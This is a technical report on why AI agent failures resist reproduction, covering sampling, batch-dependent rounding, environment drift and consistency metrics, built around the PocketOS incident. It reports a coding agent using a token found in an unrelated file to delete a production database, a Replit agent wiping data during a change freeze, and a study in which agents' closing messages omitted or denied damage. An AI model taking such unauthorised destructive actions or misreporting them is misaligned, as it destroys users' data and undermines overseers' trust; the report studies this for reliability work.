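# Why AI agent failures are hard to reproduce, and what that does to finding and fixing their causes

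## How engineers find causes by reproducing failures, and where agents break the method

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by choosing actions, such as running commands, and reading their results. Ordinary software called the harness builds the model's input text, carries out the actions and returns the results. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the last action, together with the record of its steps. Companies use agents to write code, manage cloud servers and move money, and some runs have ended in deleted data or payments to the wrong person.

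Engineers normally find the cause of a software failure by reproducing it. This is hard with agents because they are nondeterministic, meaning the same visible inputs can produce different behavior. An agent that destroyed data on Tuesday may finish the same task without trouble on Wednesday, even though nobody changed anything.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

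The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token (a key that lets one program send commands to another) and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single request to Railway, the company hosting the database, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production data on the volume along with the backups. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete volumes.

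Crane wrote the post before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered, so it describes three months of lost bookings. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News on 29 April, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that Crane and Railway had both confirmed the data was restored. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's dashboard held every deletion for 48 hours so that users could undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent called deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

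Later retellings are less reliable. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what is evidently the same incident and treats the backups as unrecoverable, which Railway's recovery contradicts. Even the two first-hand accounts disagree about token permissions, which matter for finding the cause. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. The fix depends on whether Railway lacked narrower tokens or offered them in a way that users could easily miss.

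The public record is fairly good on what happened, including the request, the token, the missing delay and the recovery, but poor on why the agent sent the request. The main evidence is the explanation the agent generated afterwards, when Crane asked for one. The agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether production used the same volume. Many outlets ran this as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. There is firmer evidence for distrusting these accounts. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and compared each agent's closing message with the actual state of the files. With Google's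 Gemini 3.5 Flash, the message omitted or denied the damage in 77 of 136 harmful runs. The PocketOS agent did admit the damage, but it wrote its explanation after the event, so the explanation is not a record of what led it to send the request.

The safety rule quoted in the agent's "confession" forbids destructive *git* commands (git is a tool for managing versions of code), but the deletion was a web request to Railway that didn't involve git. Perhaps other rules covered it; Crane wrote that the agent's wording fits both Cursor's published system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. Nobody has published the full text the agent received, so readers can't tell whether it broke an explicit prohibition or did something that no rule named. The earlier conversation, the command outputs the agent had read, and the harness settings aren't public either. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*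 (2026), a proposal for how insurers could reconstruct losses that involve AI, grades the PocketOS evidence and says that matched records of prompts, agent plans, tool calls, credentials, infrastructure and backups would raise the grade. Cursor and Anthropic could presumably have supplied some of these records, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

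No published account of the incident describes a controlled rerun, in which someone puts the same agent in the same situation many times, with and without the suspected cause. We therefore don't know whether the agent would have deleted the volume half the time or once in ten thousand runs.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers have a standard vocabulary for tracing a problem to its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is a defect in a system, and it can lie dormant for years. When something triggers the fault, it produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. If the error reaches the outside, the result is a failure, meaning that the system observably does not do what it should. The failure of one component then acts as a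 fault in whatever depends on it.

In the PocketOS case, the failure was the loss of the production database. If the agent's own account is right, the error was a false assumption in its working text that the volume belonged only to staging. Several faults could have contributed. The token with excessive permissions was a dormant fault that had been in its file without causing harm. Railway's interface carried out deletions immediately. Something about the model, its instructions or the material it had read also made deletion a likely enough next step for the agent to take it.

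In this report, a root cause is a condition whose removal is expected to stop a failure from recurring. A failure can have more than one. A token with narrower permissions would have saved the database, and so would a 48-hour delay. Railway could find and remove its own fault by reading its code, without learning why the agent acted as it did. Nobody has traced the fault on the agent's side, which is hard to do with the usual method of reproducing the failure.

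### The four-step loop

Suppose a payroll program crashes for one employee, who started work on 29 February. An engineer enters that date and sees the crash (reproduce). Other dates work, and the engineer narrows the problem to a function that adds one year to a date (isolate). The engineer corrects the function (repair), then enters 29 February again and sees no crash (confirm). This method works because the program does the same thing every time it receives that date, and each of the four steps depends on this in a different way.

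Engineers try to reproduce a failure by recreating the conditions in which it occurred. But an agent given the same prompt and files can take a harmless action instead, so a rerun without the failure does not show that the engineer got the conditions wrong or that there is no fault. Some failures in older software are also hard to reproduce, such as those in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) that arise only under the concurrent load of a live system. Agent failures can be hard to reproduce even in a single process on an idle machine.

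Outsiders who work from a public report also do not know the original inputs. Wang and colleagues failed to reproduce 12 of their 108 rebuilt scenarios. Seven were destructive actions or cloud operations, where the reports included the harmful command but little of the session leading up to it, so the researchers had to guess the rest. Anyone trying to rebuild the PocketOS deletion from Crane's post would have the same problem.

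**Isolate.** The engineer changes one thing at a time and checks whether the failure disappears, assuming that any difference in the outcome comes from that change. But an agent's outcome can vary between runs even when nobody has changed anything. If someone at PocketOS had corrected the staging credentials, rerun the task once and seen no deletion, they couldn't have known whether the credential mismatch had triggered the deletion or the agent had just acted differently this time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that a developer looking at a failed run may be unable to tell whether it reflects a real defect, an unlucky draw from the model's possible outputs, a condition in the environment or some mixture of these.

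Engineers can get around this by comparing groups of runs. Wang and colleagues did so for an earlier database deletion, in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a customer's production data during a freeze on changes. According to the report, the deletion happened because development work and the live site shared a database. The researchers built two copies of a project, one whose tests used the production database and a matched control whose tests used a temporary one. Across five current models, agents wiped the production rows in about half of the runs on the first copy and in none of 15 runs on the control. This difference between the groups justifies blaming the shared database, which no single run could have done.

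**Repair.** Fixing a fault helps if the failure would otherwise recur by the same route. An agent that finds one route closed can take another, using a different token or command, and a written instruction only changes how likely the failure is. Wang and colleagues measured this on the scenarios their models had failed most often, where 85% to 98% of runs ended in harm. Repeating the relevant rule in the user's message lowered that to 67% to 80%. That is some improvement, but a conventional program that still failed this often would not be considered fixed.

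A single passing rerun confirms a repair only if the system would certainly have failed without it. An agent that fails in one run out of twenty will pass a single rerun 95% of the time even if nothing has been repaired.

Railway's fix avoids the last two problems because it is in ordinary code. An engineer can test it without an agent by sending a deletion request and checking that the volume is still there. This is a strong argument for putting repairs outside the model wherever possible. But the test doesn't measure how often PocketOS's agent will send a destructive request to some other service that has no such delay.

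### Three meanings of "reproducible"

People who call an agent failure "not reproducible" can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

*Exact repetition* means making the same run happen again, step for step. The payroll engineer can do this without extra work. Doing it for an agent requires a record of everything that varied, including the model's own outputs, and no such record is public for the PocketOS run.

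*A stable failure rate* means that the failure recurs in roughly the same share of runs whenever the stated conditions hold, even if no two runs match. Wang and colleagues tested for this by repeating 15 of their scenarios 30 or more times with one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6-luna. In a scenario about editing a wiki without approval, the agent failed in one of three initial runs and 12 of 30 repeats. In another, where a cleanup script reaches the user's home directory, it failed in all three initial runs and all 30 repeats. Across the 15 scenarios, harm recurred in every scenario that had produced it initially and in no others. An engineer can't predict any individual run of the wiki scenario but can still use it to test a repair, which should lower the failure rate from 12 in 30 toward zero if it works.

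*Transfer* means that the same conditions also cause the failure with another model, in another harness, or in a copy that a different team has built. The Replit scenario transfers badly between models. Agents failed in about half of the runs across the five models, yet GPT-5.6-luna never failed in 60 repeats. A team testing only that model would have concluded that the shared database was harmless. But the five models agreed in most of the 108 scenarios. All of them caused harm at least once in 18 scenarios, none did in 51, and only some did in the other 39.

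Reproductions transfer less reliably between teams. Wang and colleagues had a second AI builder reconstruct 11 of the incidents from the written records, without seeing the first versions. Harm occurred at similar rates, in 11 of 30 runs on the new versions and 11 of 33 on the old. But in five of the 11 cases, one version reproduced the incident and the other didn't. With about three runs per version, some of that disagreement is probably chance. The rest would come from details that the records left out and each builder had to fill in.

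A failure can have one of these properties without the others. A perfect recording of the PocketOS run would let an engineer step through it, but would not show how often a fresh run would go the same way. A failure can recur in a steady 40% of runs with one model and never with another. A stable rate is usually the most important property for finding and removing a cause, because it lets engineers compare runs with and without the suspected cause.

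Whether a stable rate is enough depends on whether the variation in an agent's behavior changes what kind of failure this is or only makes it harder to study. The PocketOS deletion can look like a familiar accident, involving an overpowered credential and a delete command with no undo, set off by a trigger that happens to be hard to recreate. On that view, the variation is only an obstacle for the investigator. But the agent's part in the accident may have no fault behind it in the sense that Avizienis and colleagues intended, a particular defect that an engineer could locate and remove. There may be only a probability of acting badly, which depends on everything the model has read.

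## Why identical inputs lead to different runs

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate, because language models normally pick their words partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't make runs identical, because the results of a model's calculations vary slightly with how busy the server is, and the files, websites and software an agent works with keep changing.

### Sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Software called a decoder then converts the scores into probabilities and may draw the next token at random, which is known as sampling (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one.

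The standard formula for the probabilities is the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. Lowering it widens the gaps between scores, so the top token is drawn more often and unlikely tokens less often.

Suppose an agent has hit a credential error and only three next steps are at all likely. For simplicity, treat each step as a single token.

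| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 3.6 | 88% | 72% | 56% |
| Check what uses the volume | 2.6 | 12% | 26% | 34% |
| Delete the volume | 0 | 0.07% | 2% | 9% |

At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 36.6, 13.5 and 1. They add up to 51.1, so deletion has a probability of 1/51.1, or about 2%. If a thousand customers' agents reached this point, about 20 would delete a volume. All thousand would have had the same instructions, model and scores, so an engineer looking for what was different about the 20 would find only the random draw.

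A real command is several tokens long, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the model starts a delete command 4% of the time and half of those commands name the production volume, the chance of losing that volume is again 2%. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they act. The chance of deletion then depends on which reasoning the model happened to sample, and the 2% may not be visible at any single step.

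The formula doesn't work at a temperature of exactly zero, so by convention that setting means "always take the highest-scoring token". In the example, the agent would ask the user every time. Zero isn't a safe setting, though, because the agent would delete the volume every time if deletion had the highest score. Temperature zero can also make an agent worse at its job. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software issues. With a simple harness, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at zero and at its recommended temperature of 0.2.

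### Why temperature zero still varies

Even a model that always picks the most likely token often gives different answers to the same input, partly because of rounding in its calculations.

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but each score requires an enormous number of additions, so small rounding differences can still add up.

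Rounding makes the sum of the same numbers vary between runs only if the order of addition changes. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a sum among many cores that work concurrently. The usual explanation for the changing order was that the GPU combines the cores' results in whichever order they finish.

Horace He rejected that explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). GPUs have an operation that adds numbers in the order they arrive, which produces random differences, but running a language model normally doesn't use it. The lab's simplest evidence is a short program that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. The results are identical to the last bit, even though many cores are working at once.

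According to the lab, the order depends on other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches to make better use of the GPU, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, divide their work differently for different batch sizes.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. When the request is alone, the GPU splits the sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, there is enough work to give each unit whole requests, so each unit adds a request's four numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. Both orders are valid, but rounding can make their results differ.

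So the server as a whole can be deterministic, in that it would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests. An individual customer still sees variation, because the result also depends on other customers' requests, which they can't see or control. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers running on CPUs have the same problem, so avoiding GPUs would not solve it.

Besides varying the batch size, servers cut long prompts into pieces of different sizes and reuse stored work from earlier requests that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by comparing the scores that a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, produced for the same text under different server conditions in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. On default settings, the scores matched exactly in 177 of 296 comparisons that varied the batch, 49 of 90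 that varied the piece sizes, and 3 of 14 that varied the reuse of stored work. Reuse matters particularly for agents because a harness typically resends the same long, growing record to the model at every step.

At temperature zero, a rounding difference changes the output only if two tokens are nearly tied for first place. That is unlikely at any one step, but a long output has many steps. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

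The lab then repeated the test with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. Since the concurrency was still there, this is strong evidence that changes in batch size had caused the variation.

The count of 80 does not show how many answers differed in ways that matter. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace, for example, are true. For agents, the variation can affect whether a task succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues found that success rates on their benchmark still varied between runs at temperature zero.

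### Changes outside the model

All the variation described so far can occur even when a model receives the same text twice. In an agent, the text itself often differs between runs because the harness builds it from sources that change. Hydari and Iqbal sort these sources by the layer of the system where they enter. The table below regroups them by what an investigator would have to hold constant.

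| What changes | How it alters a run | What would hold it still |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | The same command returns different data or a new error | Recorded results or a restored snapshot |
| Clock and timing | The prompt contains today's date; a slow reply triggers a timeout and a retry | A simulated clock and scripted delays |
| Retrieved documents and memory | A search finds other pages; the harness adds notes from past sessions | Saved copies of everything retrieved |
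| Other users | Colleagues edit shared files or data during the run | An isolated copy of the environment |
| Harness updates | The vendor rewrites instructions, tool descriptions or retry rules | A fixed version of the harness |
| Model updates | The provider changes the model, its filters or its serving software | A fixed version, if the provider offers one |

The systems an agent acts on can change quickly. Railway changed its deletion interface after the PocketOS incident, so someone who repeated that task today with the same prompt and model would be testing a different system.

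Newer features add more variation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes an option that lets a model keep working while a tool runs and receive the result whenever it is ready. The information the model has when it makes its next choice then depends on how fast each tool responds. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes an optional setting, still in beta, that passes refused requests to a different model. For example, if safety filters block a cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 can answer it. A single run could therefore contain steps from two models, and rerunning it with only one of them would not repeat the original conditions.

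Model updates are probably the hardest of these changes for a customer to notice. OpenAI (2023) told developers that it might change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. It attached a code called a system fingerprint to each response so developers could detect these changes, but warned that outputs might occasionally differ even when the fingerprint stayed the same.

A model's name doesn't always identify which version is running, either. OpenAI's model reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says customers can use snapshots to lock in a version, but the only snapshot it lists has the same undated name as the model. Anthropic describes `claude-opus-5` as a fixed identifier. Even so, a provider can keep a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and still change the software that runs them.

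### How an early difference grows

A one-word difference between two runs would usually be harmless on its own, but it can grow because a model's output becomes part of its next input. The Feynman answers split into two versions at token 103, and by token 1,000 there were 80 versions.

An agent's actions can also widen the differences between runs, because the model reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Suppose an agent needs a credential. In one run, it looks in the project's settings, finds nothing and asks the user. In another, it searches every file it can reach and finds a powerful token in an unrelated file. With the token in its record, the model can consider commands that were unavailable in the first run. Actions can also change the environment. Once an agent has edited a file or restarted a service, every later command runs on the altered system.

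This makes it hard to say where a failure rate comes from. Suppose 10% of runs search every file, and 20% of those go on to delete the volume. The overall failure rate is 2%, as in the earlier example, but no single choice has a 2% chance of deletion. An engineer who studied only the final step would find that the model deletes the volume 20% of the time. The earlier search would look like ordinary work, but preventing it would lower the failure rate as much as fixing the final step.

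Bjarnason and colleagues studied 60,000 coding-agent runs and found that attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

But not every difference between runs grows. Two runs can word their plans differently and issue the same command, and agents with different plans can make the same correction after seeing an error message. In Wang and colleagues' cleanup-script scenario, all of GPT-5.6-luna's runs ended in harm, although they presumably differed in their details. How much the text varies between runs is therefore a poor guide to how much the outcomes vary.

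### How far engineers can remove the variation

Sampling is the easiest source of variation to control. Decoders sample using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same numbers in the same order whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. A decoder given the same scores, seed and temperature picks the same tokens, however high the temperature is.

However, a seed doesn't keep the scores the same between runs. In the three-option example, the decoder might draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose deletion if the number is above 0.98. The seed determines the number, but rounding differences can shift the threshold slightly, so a draw very close to it could lead to deletion in one run and a different choice in another.

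**Batch-invariant kernels** keep the scores the same regardless of the batch, but they are slower, because always adding in the same order rules out using the fastest arrangement for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model. They took 26 seconds on vLLM's default settings and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. After the lab improved one kernel, they took 42 seconds, 61.5% longer than with the default settings.

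Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34.35% with the two faster options in SGLang, another open-source program for running models. Most of the developers' tests showed slowdowns between 25% and 45%. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so it can repeat outputs at temperatures above zero.

The slowdown can be much greater on large models. Zhao and colleagues tested models including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, and found that batch-invariant kernels cut throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by up to 74%. Percentages for added time and lost throughput aren't directly comparable. A job that takes 34.35% longer has lost about 26% of its throughput, whereas a 74% loss makes a job take nearly four times as long.

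Making one request deterministic can also slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%.

Zhao and colleagues propose a faster method, which keeps the standard kernels and controls the batch size instead. Their system processes each prompt alone. When it generates text, it fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries so that the size never changes. In one test, a step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with this method.

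As of 2026, both major open-source programs offer deterministic modes, but these are incomplete. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes its mode as a beta. The mode supports recent hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and vLLM lists roughly 40 models on which its developers have verified it.

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. On Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM produced identical scores in every comparison. SGLang did too with one set of attention kernels (attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones). With another set, its scores matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text the model had generated token by token and the same text supplied as a prompt.

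On Google's Gemma 3-4B, both programs had mismatches in every category of test. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list, so this doesn't contradict what vLLM promises. But a team that turned the mode on without checking the list could easily believe its runs were repeatable when they weren't. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch in scores isn't necessarily a bug for every use, and many mismatches would be too small to change the chosen token.

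The program Vosti comes with a computer-checked proof that scheduling and stored work don't affect the scores, given certain assumptions about the hardware and compiler. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but ran more slowly than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

These methods work only while the rest of the setup stays the same. Zhao and colleagues do not promise identical outputs if the hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs the model is split across changes. To repeat a run from six months ago, an engineer would need the old software, the same type of machine and every tool result from the original run.

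Determinism also gives only limited help with rare failures. A deterministic agent always gives the same output for exactly the same input, but a different date or an extra comma in the prompt makes a different input. If 2% of such near-identical inputs lead to a deletion, they will still do so after an engineer sets a fixed seed. Rerunning one of these inputs 100 times would give the same result each time, and the engineer would learn nothing about the others. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

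**Hosted models.** Customers can use these modes only with models they run themselves. They can't download Claude or GPT-6, so they have only the controls the provider offers, and the newest models have fewer of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, accepted a temperature setting. Opus 4.7 and later versions return an error if a customer sets the temperature to anything but the default. Anthropic says temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on the earlier models. OpenAI tells customers to remove the temperature setting from GPT-6 requests unless they have turned off the model's reasoning. Some GPT-6 models, such as GPT-6 Luna, let customers turn reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't.

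Setting a seed doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its Chat Completions interface, describes the seed as a beta feature that works on a best-effort basis, with no guarantee of determinism. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* gives the same warning for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, and adds that requests with a higher limit on output length generally give less repeatable results, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance for a near-tie between candidate tokens to resolve differently. An agent may not be able to use the seed at all. OpenAI documents it for Chat Completions, but GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through a different interface, Responses.

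OpenAI also tells customers who use a GPT-6 model with reasoning to remove the options that return token probabilities. A customer therefore can't look up the chance that GPT-6 Astra will begin a delete command at a given step, and has to estimate it by running the agent many times and counting how often it does.

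## How much agents vary from run to run

When an agent repeats a task, the outcome is usually the same, but it differs often enough to disrupt an investigation. Toolathlon, a public benchmark of office and technical work, contains three runs by each of 22 models on 108 tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports 2,286 model-task pairs with exactly three recorded runs. The model failed all three runs in 65% of these pairs, succeeded in all three in 12.5%, and had mixed results in 22.5%.

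Some pairs that gave the same result in all three runs would probably have given mixed results with more runs. A model that succeeds half the time has a one in four chance of getting the same result three times in a row.

### Measures of consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how far repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. They call this outcome consistency:

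$$\text{Outcome consistency} = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $p_1$ is the share of runs on the first task that succeeded, and so on. A task at which the agent always succeeds contributes (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1. A task with a success rate of 0.8 contributes 0.6² = 0.36, and one with a rate of 0.5 contributes zero. A task at which the agent always fails also contributes 1, so the measure reflects how predictable the agent is, whether it succeeds or fails.

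Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and scores 1 for consistency. The second has a 60% chance of solving each task and scores 0.04. An engineer can reproduce any of the first agent's failures by rerunning the task, but when the second agent fails a task, a rerun has a 60% chance of succeeding.

Two older measures describe success over k attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

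| Success rate on one task | Outcome consistency | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as drafting a program, while pass^k suits work where every run takes effect, such as issuing refunds. Pass@k is misleading for destructive actions because a successful second attempt doesn't restore what the first one deleted.

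In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate both measures from repeated runs. If c of m runs succeeded, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The second formula divides the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With seven successes in ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so pass^5 is about 8%.

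Bjarnason and colleagues ran their coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks and applied these formulas to the results. DeepSWE-preview, in a harness called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. So in a typical set of five runs, it failed about 47% of tasks every time, solved 15.5% every time and had mixed results on 37%. Devstral-2, a stronger model in a simpler harness, had mixed results on about 27%.

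These figures also show that results vary more on some tasks than on others. If DeepSWE-preview had been equally likely to solve every task, at 34.4%, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. If each task had ended the same way on every run, both would have been 34.4%. The actual scores were in between, because the agent nearly always solved or nearly always failed many tasks, while its results on a large group of others varied from run to run.

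A benchmark's total score hides most of this variation. In the same experiment, each of the twelve configurations made ten complete passes through the 500 tasks, and its best and worst scores differed by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Lucky and unlucky results on individual tasks largely cancel out in the total, so a steady score doesn't mean that any particular failure will recur.

### Whether newer and larger models are more consistent

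Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted each task five times. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, often over many steps.
- τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

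They set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which left mainly the server-side variation described in the previous section.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. That score combines consistency, how well an agent copes with faults and rewording, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Consistency barely improved over the period, although the match between confidence and results got noticeably better.

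Agents tended to use similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. The amount of computation they used also varied a lot, especially on the GAIA benchmark.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a high consistency score to a weak model that fails every time. The researchers give this as the likely reason some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. A company has no reason to choose a small model for reliability without knowing how much of its consistency comes from repeated failure.

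The trend over time is also less certain than it looks. Reasoning models, including several of the newest models, didn't accept a temperature setting, so they ran with the provider's defaults. If those defaults included random sampling, the study compared newer models that sampled randomly to older ones that didn't, which could hide some improvement.

Running each task five times also inflates the scores. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score zero, but five runs can't split evenly, and its average score would be 0.2. This affects all 15 models alike, so it wouldn't create or hide a trend, but scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. On τ-bench, a single task also makes up almost 4% of a model's score.

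The published version corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong.

### Where runs diverge, and whether it matters

Two runs can differ in many ways without changing the result. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tried to separate these harmless differences from the harmful ones. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs. The tasks included finding a contact and scheduling a meeting. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same request, so any difference between runs came from the model or the servers running it.

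Yagubyan compared the order in which runs called tools, the arguments they passed (such as a search phrase or a date) and the final answer. On a scale where 1 means that all ten runs matched, tool order averaged 0.87 and arguments 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final answers were identical. Vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, produced much more variation in arguments than precise ones did, and the choice of model had no significant effect on this variation.

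When runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan recommends monitoring those steps to catch most of the variation. But even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so there was little room for runs to diverge later. The coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues studied are better evidence of early divergence, because they were much longer.

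Runs were more often correct when a model used tools in a similar order across its runs on a task. Where that similarity was at least 0.9, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Variation in arguments had no significant relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan calls it benign.

Part of this result comes from the scoring, which marked a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool, and such a run would usually have a different tool order too. Ambiguous tasks could also make runs both less similar and less successful, without either causing the other. The finding about arguments probably doesn't apply to dangerous commands. It doesn't matter whether an agent searches for "Alice" or "alice", but a delete command with the wrong volume name can erase a company's production data instead of its test data.

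#### Lee's comparison of successes and failures

Lee's design avoids some of these problems by comparing a model's successful runs with its own failed runs on the same task. It uses the 515 model-task pairs in Toolathlon that had both successes and failures. A weaker model or a harder task therefore can't explain why one run in a pair failed and another succeeded.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. Lee left out runs by models from the same family as the model being scored, to avoid comparing a model with itself. Lee then scored how closely each run's tools matched the list by dividing the number of tools in both by the number in either. If the list has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

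In the 488 pairs with enough data, successful runs scored an average of 0.060 higher than failed ones (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. But the successful run had the higher score in only 59.8% of pairs.

Halfway through the runs, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, and it became clear only near the end. Using a tool outside the list also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it. Lee concludes that agents drift away from the usual solution, that each departure makes another more likely, and that this drift causes failures.

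The design doesn't support that last step, because randomness in a run's draws doesn't make tool choice a randomized treatment. Lee plausibly assumes that the draws are unrelated to whether the run was going to succeed. But they affect everything the agent does, including how it reads a document and which file it edits, not just which tool it chooses.

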